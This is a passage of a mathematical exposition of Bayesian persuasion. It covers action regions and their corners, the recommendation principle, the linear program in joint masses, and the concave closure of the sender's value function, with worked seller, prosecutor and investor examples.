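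The receiver could ignore such an action without lowering his expected payoff, but ignoring it can lower the sender's. If the seller earns 3 on a rental, a buyer at (1/3, 0, 2/3) rents under the tie-breaking assumption. The scheme that earned her 0.9 gives him this belief with probability 0.3, so it now earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.2. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct problems in which every optimal scheme must induce an action that is best at only one belief, so these problems are very hard for a sender who has to learn the regions by trial and error.

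A region without volume always lies inside a region with volume. The full regions together cover the simplex, so any belief in the relative interior of the thin region C_a (away from its ends or edges) belongs to some full region C_b. On C_a, the payoff from a minus the payoff from b is linear and never negative. It is zero at that belief, where both actions are best, so it is zero on all of C_a, and C_a lies inside C_b. In the example, the segment for renting is the border between buying product 2 and buying nothing. This thin region exists only by a coincidence of payoffs. At a cost of 0.9 instead of 1, the rental would be best for p₂ between 9/14 and 11/16, a band with positive area.

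### Counting the corners

A corner of C_a is a belief at which enough inequalities hold with equality to determine it completely. Since its entries sum to 1, a belief has |Ω| − 1 free entries, where |Ω| is the number of states, and fixing them takes |Ω| − 1 independent equations. The candidates are the |A| − 1 comparisons with rival actions, where |A| is the number of actions, and the |Ω| conditions that probabilities are not negative. Each corner comes from a different choice among these |A| + |Ω| − 1 inequalities, so C_a has at most

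(|A| + |Ω| − 1 choose |Ω| − 1)

corners.

The bound for the buyer is (5 choose 2) = 10. Each candidate corner of the region for buying nothing comes from treating two of its five inequalities as equations and solving them. Two of the ten pairs are contradictory, such as p₁ = 2/3 with p₁ = 0. Three more give points outside the region. For example, p₁ = p₂ = 2/3 would require p₀ = −1/3. The remaining five pairs give the corners of a pentagon. The regions for the two products are triangles, each with one ninth of the area of the belief triangle, and the pentagon has the other seven ninths. Together the three regions have seven distinct corners.

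| Corner (p₀, p₁, p₂) | Best choices for the buyer | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | nothing | buys nothing |
| (0, 1, 0) | product 1 | buys product 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | product 2 | buys product 2 |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | product 1, nothing | buys product 1 |
| (0, 2/3, 1/3) | product 1, nothing | buys product 1 |
| (1/3, 0, 2/3) | product 2, nothing | buys product 2 |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3) | product 2, nothing | buys product 2 |

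Arieli and colleagues describe the same pattern for any number n of risky actions when the receiver takes each one only if its state has probability above a fixed threshold greater than one half. The regions have one corner at certainty about each of the n + 1 states. Each risky action adds n more, one on each edge of the simplex that starts at the corner for that action's state. The total is n² + n + 1, or 111 for ten products. The region for buying nothing has 101 of these corners, while the general bound is 352,716. The bound is therefore often very loose, but the number of corners can grow exponentially when the numbers of states and actions increase together.

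### Why regions share their corners

Every corner in the table is a corner of each region that contains it. Arieli and colleagues call beliefs with this property outer points, a term from work by Lipnowski and Mathevet. All corners of action regions are outer points, whatever the payoffs. The sender always has an optimal scheme that induces only these beliefs.

To prove it, let q be a corner of C_a that also lies in C_b, and suppose q is not a corner of C_b. Then q lies strictly between two other beliefs in C_b, and the segment joining them stays in C_b because C_b is convex. On this segment the envelope U equals the expected payoff from b, so it is linear. The expected payoff from a is also linear, never exceeds U, and equals U at q. If the two differed anywhere on the segment, they would cross at q, and the payoff from a would exceed U on one side. So they are equal on the whole segment,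 which therefore lies in C_a too. This puts q strictly between two beliefs in C_a, so q cannot be a corner of C_a.

The proof assumes that all the regions come from a single envelope. The division into A, B and C above has no such envelope, and the belief (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is a corner of B and of C but lies in the middle of an edge of A.

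## Why can the sender simply recommend actions, and how does that make the problem a linear program?

The seller needs only three messages: "buy product 1", "buy product 2" and "buy nothing". If a sender can bring about a pattern of actions with some signaling scheme, she can also do so by recommending actions that the receiver is willing to take. This result, called the recommendation principle, follows from the convexity of the action regions and turns the sender's problem into a linear program.

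### Merging signals

Take any signaling scheme π, and let S_a be the set of signals after which the receiver takes action a. Now build a new scheme that sends the signal "a" whenever the old one would have sent a signal from S_a:

π′(a | ω) = Σ π(s | ω),

where the sum runs over the signals s in S_a. The new scheme is a direct scheme, because its signals are recommended actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow call such a scheme "straightforward" when the receiver always follows the recommendations.

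To prove that he does, we need his posterior after the recommendation. Write P(s) for the overall probability of signal s. By Bayes' rule, his posterior after "a" is

μ_a = Σ P(s) μ_s / Σ P(s),

with both sums over S_a. This is a weighted average of the posteriors that led him to a under the old scheme. All of those beliefs lie in the action region C_a, which is convex, so their average lies in C_a too, and a is still a best choice. The new scheme leads to each action with the same probability as before in every state, so neither player's expected payoff changes.

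The receiver may have more than one best action at μ_a. Suppose b is as good for him as a there. His payoff from a minus his payoff from b is zero at μ_a, the average of the old posteriors, and is never negative at any of them, so it must be zero at each. He was therefore indifferent between a and b after every old signal, and he took a because the sender liked it at least as much as b. Her expected payoff from each action is also linear in the belief, so she likes a at least as much as b at μ_a, and the tie-breaking assumption still allows a.

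Suppose the seller has two signals in favor of product 2. In state 2 she sends "certain" half the time and "likely" half the time. In state 0 she sends "likely" with probability 1/12. The buyer's posterior is (0, 0, 1) after "certain", which has probability 0.1, and (1/3, 0, 2/3) after "likely", which has probability 0.15. He buys product 2 in both cases. If the seller merges the two signals into one recommendation, that recommendation has probability 0.25 and gives the buyer the posterior (0.2, 0, 0.8). He still buys product 2, and his expected payoff from these purchases remains 0.1. The merger removes only information that never affected his choice.

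A recommendation can be much coarser than the state. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, describe an investor who must buy one of two stocks on the advice of a financial adviser. Each stock is independently low, moderate or high with equal probability. A low stock has a short-term return of 0, a moderate one slightly more than 1, and a high one 2, but only moderate stocks do well in the long run. The investor cares about short-term returns, while the adviser cares about long-term returns. With full disclosure, the investor buys a high stock whenever one is available, so he buys a moderate one with probability 1/3. With no disclosure, the probability is also 1/3.

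The adviser does best by recommending the moderate stock when exactly one is moderate and choosing between the two by a fair coin toss otherwise. When exactly one stock is moderate, it returns slightly more than 1, while the other is equally likely to be low or high and returns 1 on average. In the remaining cases, the coin toss makes the two stocks equally good on average. The investor therefore follows the advice and buys a moderate stock whenever there is one, which has probability 5/9. The adviser needs only two signals, even though there are nine states.

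### The revelation principle

The recommendation principle resembles an older result in mechanism design, the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson presented in a 1979 article. It applies when a designer does not know the players' private information, such as how much each bidder in an auction would pay. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which the players report their information, honesty is an equilibrium, and the outcome is the same. The direct mechanism computes what each player would have done in the original one and does it for him. Similarly, a sender can work out which action the receiver would choose after each signal and recommend that action instead of sending the signal.

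Kamenica and Gentzkow call the two results closely analogous, although only the sender designs the information. Players report to a mechanism designer, who has to make honesty worthwhile for them, whereas a sender recommends an action to the receiver and has to make following it worthwhile.

Both principles raise the question of what happens when players have several best responses. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) proves that a designer loses nothing by using truthful direct mechanisms in every finite environment if and only if she judges each mechanism by the equilibrium that is best for her. If she uses any other criterion, there are two-player environments where an indirect mechanism with a single equilibrium beats every direct one.

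Persuasion of a single receiver is less delicate, because merging would be harmless even if ties went against the sender. The argument about indifference above would then work in reverse. The receiver would have taken a because it was the worst for the sender among his optimal actions, and it would remain the worst at the average belief.

### The program in joint masses

A direct scheme consists of a probability π(a | ω) for each action and state. It helps to multiply these probabilities by the prior:

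x(a, ω) = μ₀(ω) π(a | ω).

The joint mass x(a, ω) is the probability that the state is ω and the sender recommends a. After this recommendation, the receiver's posterior for state ω is x(a, ω) divided by the total mass of the recommendation, Σ x(a, ω′). He prefers a to b if his posterior satisfies the inequality for the region C_a. Multiplying that inequality by the total mass gives

Σ x(a, ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0,

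where the sum runs over the states. This is the obedience constraint for a against b. It is linear in x, even though the posterior is a ratio. If the sender never recommends a, all its masses are zero and the constraint holds automatically.

The sender's whole problem is now a linear program:

- maximize Σ x(a, ω) v(a, ω), summed over all actions and states,
- subject to Σ_a x(a, ω) = μ₀(ω) for each state ω,
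- Σ_ω x(a, ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for each pair of different actions a and b,
- x(a, ω) ≥ 0 for each action and state.

The equations require the sender to recommend an action in every state. Vohra, Toikka and Vohra (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion: Reduced form approach*, use this program for senders who care only about the action, and they trace it to Myerson (1991) and Bergemann and Morris (2016). Dughmi and Xu write the same program with the probabilities π(a | ω) as variables and call the obedience constraints incentive compatibility.

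Every obedient direct scheme satisfies these constraints. Conversely, dividing any x that satisfies them by the prior gives a scheme that the receiver is willing to follow. If he is indifferent and the tie-breaking assumption leads him to a different action, the sender gains from the change. No such gain is possible at the maximum, so the value of the program is the best payoff she can get from any scheme. Arieli and colleagues note that the solution is unique except for coincidental payoffs.

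The averaging condition is linear in the joint masses of states and recommendations. Each joint mass is the overall probability of a recommendation times the posterior probability of a state given that recommendation. If the sender chose those two probabilities separately, the condition would multiply one unknown by another.

The program has |Ω||A| variables, |Ω| equations and |A|(|A| − 1) obedience constraints. The prosecutor's program has four variables and two obedience constraints. A seller with ten products and eleven states has a program with 121 variables and 110 obedience constraints. These numbers grow polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, whereas the number of corners of the action regions can grow exponentially. A computer can solve such a program quickly if there are few enough states to list.

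The set of points that satisfy the constraints is a polytope, because it is defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities and is bounded, with x(a, ω) between 0 and μ₀(ω). It is never empty, since the sender can always use full disclosure and recommend the receiver's best action in each state. The objective therefore reaches its maximum at one or more corners of the polytope. Without the tie-breaking assumption, the obedience constraints would have to be strict, and the set would exclude part of its boundary, which may include the maximum, as in the prosecutor's case.

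Convexity also has a practical meaning. The average of two obedient schemes, x and y, describes a sender who secretly tosses a coin to choose between them and then sends the chosen scheme's recommendation. The receiver's posterior after each recommendation is an average of the posteriors under x and y, so he still obeys. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that a sender gains nothing by randomizing over schemes, since a single scheme can always reproduce the result.

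We can arrange the masses in a table with one row for each state and one column for each action. Each row adds up to the prior probability of its state. The column x(a, ·), divided by its total, is the posterior after recommendation a, and the obedience constraints for a hold exactly when this posterior lies in C_a. Those constraints involve no other column, so only the row totals connect the columns. The sender therefore divides the prior into one column per action, each a scaled copy of some belief in that action's region.

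### Solving the buyer example by hand

The buyer example has nine variables, three equations and six obedience constraints. Write x₁(0), x₁(1) and x₁(2) for the masses of "buy product 1" in the three states, x₂ for those of "buy product 2" and xₙ for those of "buy nothing". The buyer gets 1 from a suitable product and −2 from an unsuitable one, so he obeys a recommendation to buy product 1 rather than nothing if

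x₁(1) − 2x₁(0) − 2x₁(2) ≥ 0.

The unsuitable mass x₁(0) + x₁(2) can therefore be at most half the suitable mass x₁(1). The seller can add up to half a unit of state 0 to each unit of suitable mass, and so can sell at most 1.5 units per unit of suitable mass. The constraint for product 2 against nothing is the same with states 1 and 2 swapped.

The seller's payoff is the total mass of product 1 plus twice the total mass of product 2. The suitable masses x₁(1) and x₂(2) are at most 0.2 each, because these are the prior probabilities of states 1 and 2. She therefore sells each product with probability at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 and earns at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9. To reach this bound she has to use all of state 1 for product 1 and all of state 2 for product 2, and add 0.1 of state 0 to each. The remaining 0.4 of state 0 goes to "buy nothing". This solution is unique:

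| State | Buy nothing | Buy product 1 | Buy product 2 | Total (prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the signaling scheme that earned the seller 0.9 earlier, and dividing each column by its total gives that scheme's three posteriors.

The seller never steers the buyer to product 2 in state 1, even though she would earn 2 rather than 1 by doing so. Mass from state 1 is as unsuitable for product 2 as mass from state 0, and the unsuitable mass assigned to product 2 is already at its limit of 0.1. For each unit of state 1 she added, she would have to remove a unit of state 0. Sales of product 2 would stay the same, and sales of product 1 would fall by 1.5 units for each unit moved.

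An obedience constraint binds if it holds with equality, which means that the buyer is indifferent. The left-hand sides of the six constraints at the solution are:

| Recommendation | Tempting alternative | Buyer's gain from obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Buy product 1 | nothing | 0 (binds) |
| Buy product 2 | nothing | 0 (binds) |
| Buy product 1 | product 2 | 0.6 |
| Buy product 2 | product 1 | 0.6 |
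| Buy nothing | product 1 | 0.8 |
| Buy nothing | product 2 | 0.8 |

Two obedience constraints bind, and four masses are zero. With the three row equations, this gives nine equations in nine variables. They have only one solution, so the solution is a corner of the polytope.

Both purchase constraints bind, so the buyer is indifferent between buying the recommended product and buying nothing. The buyer's expected payoff is therefore 0, compared with 0.4 under full disclosure. Starting from full disclosure, the seller reaches the optimum by moving probability 0.1 of state 0 from "buy nothing" to each product. This raises her expected payoff by 0.3 and lowers the buyer's by 0.4, so their sum falls from 1 to 0.9.

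### Receivers for whom merging fails

The proof used only one fact about the receiver, that the beliefs at which he takes a given action form a convex set. Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, show that when a receiver's choice depends only on his posterior, the principle holds for every prior if and only if each action's set of beliefs is convex.

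To prove necessity, suppose that the receiver takes a at beliefs q and q′ but not at some mixture of them, and let that mixture be the prior. The sender can split the prior into q and q′, after which the receiver always takes a. To achieve the same result, a direct scheme would have to recommend a in every state. That recommendation is uninformative, so his belief stays at the prior, where he does not take a.

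The belief regions can be convex even when the receiver's payoff is not linear in his belief. If one of two actions pays him p² when his probability for state 1 is p, and the other pays a constant, each action is best on an interval, so the sender can still simply recommend actions. If the receiver has private knowledge of his own payoffs, she can instead recommend a plan that lists an action for each type of receiver she might face. The beliefs at which every type is willing to follow a given plan form an intersection of convex sets, which is convex.

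The condition can fail when the receiver cares about his beliefs themselves as well as his actions. A patient, for example, may dislike knowing a diagnosis. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, give an example with two states and two actions. Action 0 gives the receiver 0, and action 1 gives him ν(1 − ν) − 1/9, where ν is his probability for one of the states. Since ν(1 − ν) is larger when he is less certain, he prefers action 1 only when he is unsure enough. Suppose the prior is 0.6 and the sender's signals move him to 0.1 with probability 3/8 and to 0.9 with probability 5/8. He takes action 0 at both beliefs, because ν(1 − ν) is 0.09, which is less than 1/9 (about 0.11). If the sender merges the two signals into "take action 0", his belief stays at 0.6, where ν(1 − ν) is 0.24, and he takes action 1.

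Even so, recommendations are enough for one kind of sender. Lipnowski and Mathevet assume that she wants whatever is best for the receiver, and that he dislikes information for its own sake, so his payoff from each action is concave in his belief. Suppose she takes a scheme that is best for him and merges all the signals that lead to the same action into one recommendation. Because his payoffs are concave, following the recommendations would leave him at least as well off as before. He is therefore willing to obey, since if he could do strictly better by disobeying, the original scheme would not have been the best one. Lipnowski and Mathevet warn that the result may not hold if the two players' interests conflict. It can also fail if the receiver enjoys information, because when he has only one action, a recommendation to take it tells him nothing.

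Some receivers respond to the whole distribution of posteriors, not only to the one they end up with. Murra-Anton and colleagues show that the principle then needs a stronger condition, which they call convex posterior pooling. An action that is best at several posteriors must remain best after the sender pools them and thereby changes the distribution.

Their counterexample is a chief executive who can invest in a project worth 1 or −1 to shareholders. If she invests, she gets a private benefit of 0.4 plus the project's expected value, but she loses 0.5 in reputation if no report she could have received would have justified investing. Suppose a report moves her probability of success to 0.35 or 0.55, with equal chances. The project's expected value is then −0.3 after the worse report and 0.1 after the better one. Because the better report would justify investing, she avoids the reputation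 loss and invests after either report, for a payoff of 0.1 or 0.5. If the two reports are merged into one recommendation to invest, her probability of success is 0.45 and the expected value is −0.1. No possible report now justifies investing, so it would pay her 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2, and she refuses. Her action regions are convex for any fixed distribution of posteriors, so convexity alone does not guarantee that reports can be merged into recommendations.

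Mistakes in updating can also break the principle. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) attributes this point to a 2022 article by de Clippel and Zhang and explains that biased beliefs need not average the way Bayesian posteriors do. The principle still holds if the receiver distorts any mixture of two beliefs into a mixture of the two distorted beliefs. *Persuasive Calibration* proves the principle for a model in which the sender chooses a bias along with the scheme.

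Even with a fully rational receiver, the sender can do worse by only recommending actions if she does not know the prior from which he updates. In an example from *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), a receiver decides whether to act, and acting gives him −1, 0 or 1 in the three states. The sender wants him to act and knows only that the prior belongs to a certain set. She looks for the scheme that maximizes the probability of action under the least favorable prior in that set. The best direct scheme guarantees a probability of 1/4, while an indirect one guarantees 3/10.

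To see how extra signals help, suppose one signal is sent only in the neutral state, and another is sent in the good state and occasionally in the bad one. The receiver acts on the first signal under any prior, because he breaks ties in the sender's favor. He acts on the second only if the good state is likely enough relative to the bad one. Merging the two signals does no harm under priors where he would act on both. Under other priors, he doesn't act on the merged signal, so the sender also loses the action she would have gotten in the neutral state.

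### A receiver who looks at the worst outcomes

A more systematic failure occurs with receivers who fear large losses. Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, studies a receiver who ranks actions by conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure in finance. Conditional value-at-risk at level r is the average payoff over the worst fraction r of outcomes.

For example, an investor might judge an investment by its average payoff over the worst half of outcomes. He can keep his money, which pays 0, or make an investment that pays −2 in state 0, 1 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. At the belief (0.1, 0.9, 0), the worst half consists of probability 0.1 of losing 2 and probability 0.4 of gaining 1, so the average is (−0.2 + 0.4)/0.5 = 0.4. At (0.3, 0, 0.7), it consists of probability 0.3 of losing 2 and probability 0.2 of gaining 4, and the average is again 0.4. He invests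 at both beliefs. Halfway between them, at (0.2, 0.45, 0.35), the worst half consists of probability 0.2 of losing 2 and probability 0.3 of gaining 1, so the average is −0.2 and he keeps his money. The gains of 4 that offset the losses at the second belief are no longer in the worst half, because the smaller gains of 1 take their place.

If the prior is the halfway belief, a sender with two different signals can get the receiver to invest every time, but one with a single recommendation to invest cannot. Chen proves that with two states and two actions each region is still an interval, so this failure can occur only with a third state or a third action.

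One remedy is to let several signals recommend the same action, as *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) does. Its program requires only that the total mass assigned to an action, after rescaling, lie in the convex hull of that action's region. The sender can then split the rescaled belief into beliefs inside the region and recommend the same action at each. The halfway belief above lies in the convex hull of the region for investing, although not in the region itself.

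Chen's remedy keeps the problem a linear program. With finitely many states, the conditional value-at-risk of an action is the largest of several linear functions of the belief, and Chen calls these functions facets. There is one for each payoff t that the action can yield, and it gives the value

t − (1/r) Σ q(ω) max(t − u(a, ω), 0)

at belief q. For the investment, the three facets are −2, −5q₀ + q₁ + q₂ and −8q₀ − 2q₁ + 4q₂, where qᵢ is the probability of state i. The active facet at a belief is the one with the highest value there. It is the second at (0.1, 0.9, 0) and the third at (0.3, 0, 0.7), which is why merging those two signals goes wrong.

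A signal in Chen's program therefore specifies an action and its active facet. The beliefs at which action a is best and a given facet of it is active form a polytope, because they satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, one comparing that facet with each facet of every action. Signals with the same action and active facet can be merged safely, by the same argument as before. The program has a joint mass for each combination of state, action and facet. Its obedience constraints compare facets instead of actions, and its objective and row equations are the same as in the standard program.

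An action has at most as many facets as there are states, so there are at most |A||Ω| action-facet pairs and |A||Ω|² variables. The investor's problem has four pairs, three for investing and one for keeping his money, so it has 12 variables instead of the usual 6. The method works for any receiver whose value for each action is the largest of finitely many linear functions, provided that we can list those functions.

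## How is the optimum found in the belief simplex when there are three or more states?

The linear program in joint masses gives the sender's best scheme for one prior at a time. Working directly with the receiver's beliefs takes more geometry, but it gives the sender's best payoff for every prior at once and shows why she induces some beliefs and avoids others.

### The sender's value function

At belief q the receiver takes one of his best actions, and in a tie he takes the one the sender prefers. Her value function is therefore

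v̂(q) = max Σ q(ω) v(a, ω),

where the maximum runs over the actions a that are best for the receiver at q, and the sum runs over the states.

Inside an action region only one action is best, so v̂ is linear there. In the buyer example, the seller's payoff does not depend on the state, so v̂ is constant on each region. It equals 0 on the pentagon where the buyer buys nothing, 1 where p₁ ≥ 2/3 and 2 where p₂ ≥ 2/3. The graph is a floor with platforms in two corners of the triangle. If complaints about an unsuitable product 2 cost the seller 0.5 each, her expected payoff from selling it would be 1.5 + 0.5p₂, and the higher platform would slope up toward the corner for state 2.

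At the border between two regions, v̂ usually jumps because the receiver switches actions, but his own best payoff does not jump because he is indifferent there. He breaks ties in the sender's favor, so v̂ takes the higher value on the border. This makes v̂ upper semicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of beliefs approaches a limit, the sender's payoff at the limit is at least the limit of her payoffs along the sequence. With finitely many actions, the receiver must take some action a infinitely often along the sequence. The inequalities that define C_a are weak, so a is still a best choice at the limit, and the sender gets at least her payoff from a.

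Upper semicontinuity guarantees that a best scheme exists for every prior.

### The concave closure

The graph of v̂ consists of the points (q, v̂(q)), each with a position in the simplex and a height. Take any Bayes plausible distribution τ and average the points above its posteriors, weighted by τ. The result lies directly above the prior, at a height equal to the sender's expected payoff. The payoffs she can get at prior μ₀ are therefore the heights of the points above μ₀ in the convex hull of the graph. Her best payoff is the greatest of these:

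V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ) v̂(μ), over all Bayes plausible τ.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call V the concave closure of v̂. Aumann and Maschler's name for it was the concavification.

V is also the smallest concave function that lies on or above v̂. It lies on or above v̂ because the sender can disclose nothing. It is concave because a sender whose prior is an average of two beliefs can split the prior into those two and use the best scheme for each. Any concave function g that lies on or above v̂ satisfies g(μ₀) ≥ Σ τ(μ) g(μ) ≥ Σ τ(μ) v̂(μ) for every Bayes plausible τ, so g is at least V.

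With two states, the closure is like a string pulled tight over the graph. For the prosecutor, it rises in a straight line from 0 at certain innocence to 1 at a 0.5 probability of guilt, then stays at 1. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6, her conviction rate.

Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, has a two-state example with more corners. Let p be the probability of the second state. The receiver takes action a when p is at most 0.2, b between 0.2 and 0.6, c between 0.6 and 0.8, and d above 0.8. The sender gets 0.3 − p from a, 1.2 − 2p from b, 2p − 0.8 from c and 3p − 2.3 from d. At the five corners of the receiver's regions, with ties in her favor, she gets:

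| p | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v̂(p) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the prior is 0.5, the sender gets 0.2 without disclosure. The concave envelope of her payoff is flat at 0.8 between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, so her best scheme moves the receiver's belief to 0.2 half the time and to 0.8 the other half.

### When does the sender gain?

The sender gains from persuasion if V(μ₀) > v̂(μ₀). Kamenica and Gentzkow give a test that does not require V. Let a₀ be the action the receiver takes at the prior. There is information the sender would share if some belief μ satisfies

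v̂(μ) > Σ μ(ω) v(a₀, ω).

A sender who privately came to hold belief μ would want the receiver to act on μ rather than on the prior. If the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, the condition requires only that at some belief the receiver takes an action the sender prefers to a₀.

If there is no such information, she cannot gain. At every posterior μ, v̂(μ) is at most her expected payoff from a₀ at that belief. This payoff is linear in the belief, so its average over the posteriors equals her payoff from a₀ at the prior, which she gets by disclosing nothing.

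If there is such information and the receiver strictly prefers a₀ at the prior, the sender gains. Because every state has positive prior probability, the line from μ to the prior can be extended slightly beyond the prior to a belief μ′. If μ′ is close enough to the prior, the receiver still takes a₀ there. The sender can split the prior into μ and μ′. If he took a₀ at both, she would get exactly her payoff without disclosure. He does take it at μ′, but at μ he takes an action she strictly prefers.

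In the buyer example, let μ be certainty of state 2. The seller can split the prior into (0, 0, 1) with probability 0.2 and (0.75, 0.25, 0) with probability 0.8. She earns 0.4, well below 0.9, but the test establishes only that she gains something. The test also applies at priors where the buyer would buy product 1 without any information, such as (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), because the seller would rather sell him product 2.

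If the judge is indifferent between two actions at the prior, the prosecutor may be unable to gain from persuasion. Suppose the judge may acquit, fine or imprison a defendant, which is worth 0, 2 and 3 to the prosecutor. He fines when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 and imprisons when it is at least 0.8. If the prior is exactly 0.5, he fines everyone and the prosecutor gets 2. She would share proof of guilt if she had it, since she prefers prison to a fine. But any investigation that sometimes raises the judge's belief must sometimes lower it below 0.5, where he acquits. For example, an investigation that brings him to 0.8 as often as possible does so with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which gives her an expected payoff of only 1.875. At every belief, her payoff is at most four times the judge's probability of guilt. That probability must average 0.5, so no investigation can give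 her an expected payoff above 2.

Such priors are rare. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that with finitely many actions, the receiver strictly prefers one action at almost every prior. They reason that he is indifferent between two actions at only finitely many beliefs, which is correct for two states. With three states he is indifferent along whole lines, but their conclusion still holds because lines have no area. They add that the sender's gain from persuasion may become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows.

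If v̂ is concave, it equals its own concave closure, so the sender never gains at any prior. If v̂ is convex, full disclosure is optimal at every prior. For example, v̂ is convex when both players have the same payoffs, because it is then the receiver's own envelope.

### Only the corners matter

With four states, the beliefs fill a tetrahedron, and the graph of v̂ needs a fourth dimension. Kamenica and Gentzkow's test for a gain still applies, but it gives neither the size of the gain nor the scheme. Examining v̂ only near the prior can miss the best posteriors, which may be far away. A computer could evaluate v̂ on a grid of beliefs, but the grid grows quickly with the number of states. With probabilities in steps of 0.01, it has 5,151 beliefs for three states and almost 47 trillion for eleven.

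The sender can consider a much shorter list of beliefs, because there is always an optimal scheme that induces only outer points. Mensch credits this result to a 2017 paper by Lipnowski and Mathevet.

To prove it, take any scheme and any belief q that it induces, and let a be the action the receiver takes at q. Since C_a is a polytope, q is a weighted average of its corners, q = Σ λᵢ qᵢ. Replace q with these corners, giving qᵢ the probability τ(q) λᵢ. The average belief does not change, so the new distribution is still Bayes plausible. Action a is still a best choice at every corner, so the sender gets at least her payoff from a there:

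Σ λᵢ v̂(qᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢ Σ qᵢ(ω) v(a, ω) = v̂(q).

The equality holds because her payoff from a fixed action is linear in the belief. Doing this for every belief in the scheme never lowers her payoff and leaves only corners of action regions, all of which are outer points.

The split can raise the sender's payoff if it creates a tie. In Mensch's example, suppose she moves the receiver's belief from 0.5 to 0.4 with probability 3/4 and to 0.8 with probability 1/4. Her payoff is 0.4 at the first belief and 0.8 at the second, or 0.5 on average. The belief 0.4 lies in the region for b, whose corners are 0.2 and 0.6. Splitting 0.4 evenly between these corners would leave her payoff unchanged if the receiver kept taking b. But at 0.6 he is indifferent between b and c, and he takes c, which gives her 0.4 instead of 0. Her expected payoff rises to 0.65. The new scheme is still not optimal, since it gives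 positive probability to 0.6, where v̂ is below the closure.

With a finite list of beliefs, the only unknowns are their probabilities, and the sender's problem is again a linear program:

- maximize Σ τ(q) v̂(q),
- subject to Σ τ(q) q(ω) = μ₀(ω) for each state ω,
- τ(q) ≥ 0 for each outer point q,

where the sums run over the outer points. Adding up the equations shows that the weights sum to 1. The program needs no obedience constraints, because v̂ already takes the receiver's response into account.

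Lipnowski and Mathevet proved a related theorem in their 2015 paper on receivers who care about their own beliefs. It replaces the action regions with any suitable collection of convex sets that cover the simplex, provided that the value function is convex on each. They apply it to a politician who must decide whether to go to war and can first seek expert advice. She loses support in proportion to how far her announced belief moves from the one she campaigned on, which is the prior. Her payoff is convex on each side of the prior, so the only outer points are the prior and certainty of each state. Every distribution on these three beliefs that averages to the prior is a random choice between learning nothing and learning everything. She should therefore learn either everything or nothing, whatever the costs and benefits of the war.

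The outer points depend only on the receiver's payoffs, so one can list them without knowing the sender's. Mensch uses this to test whether a receiver's choices could result from optimal persuasion. The analyst knows the receiver's payoffs and the prior, and sees how often he takes each action in each state. Suppose the data imply the beliefs 0.4 and 0.8 from the example. The belief 0.4 is an average of 0.2 and the prior 0.5, with weights 1/3 and 2/3. Action b is a best choice at both 0.2 and 0.5, so a sender could produce the same choices with a scheme that sometimes leaves the receiver at the prior. If the original scheme were optimal, this one would be too. But a sender who gains from persuasion could improve on it by splitting the prior again, so she would not choose the original scheme, whatever her payoffs. Since only finitely many replacement beliefs matter, Mensch obtains a finite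 test, which also applies to choices from several sets of actions.

### The buyer example for every prior

The buyer example has seven outer points, the corners of its three regions. The closure is the smallest concave function that is at least as high as v̂ at all seven. It is the minimum of three linear functions of the prior:

V(p₀, p₁, p₂) = min(1.5p₁ + 3p₂, p₀ + p₁ + 2.5p₂, 2).

We find each function by fitting a plane through the seller's payoffs at three outer points. The first plane passes through payoffs of 0 at (1, 0, 0), 1 at (1/3, 2/3, 0) and 2 at (1/3, 0, 2/3). The table gives the height of each plane at every outer point.

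| Outer point | Seller's payoff | 1.5p₁ + 3p₂ | p₀ + p₁ + 2.5p₂ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, the smallest of the three heights is at least the seller's payoff. The minimum of linear functions is concave, so it lies on or above v̂ throughout the triangle. It is also the lowest concave function that does. Each linear function is the smallest of the three on one area of the triangle and equals her payoff at that area's corners. Any concave function on or above v̂ is therefore at least as high as the linear function at those corners, and so throughout the area.

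| Priors | Corners of the area | Share of the triangle | Seller's best payoff | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ ≥ 1/3 | (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0), (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 4/9 | 1.5p₁ + 3p₂ | buys product 1 with probability 1.5p₁ and product 2 with probability 1.5p₂ |
| p₀ ≤ 1/3 and p₂ ≤ 2/3 | (1/3, 2/3, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 4/9 | p₀ + p₁ + 2.5p₂ | buys product 2 with probability 1.5p₂, otherwise product 1 |
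| p₂ ≥ 2/3 | (0, 0, 1), (1/3, 0, 2/3), (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 1/9 | 2 | always buys product 2 |

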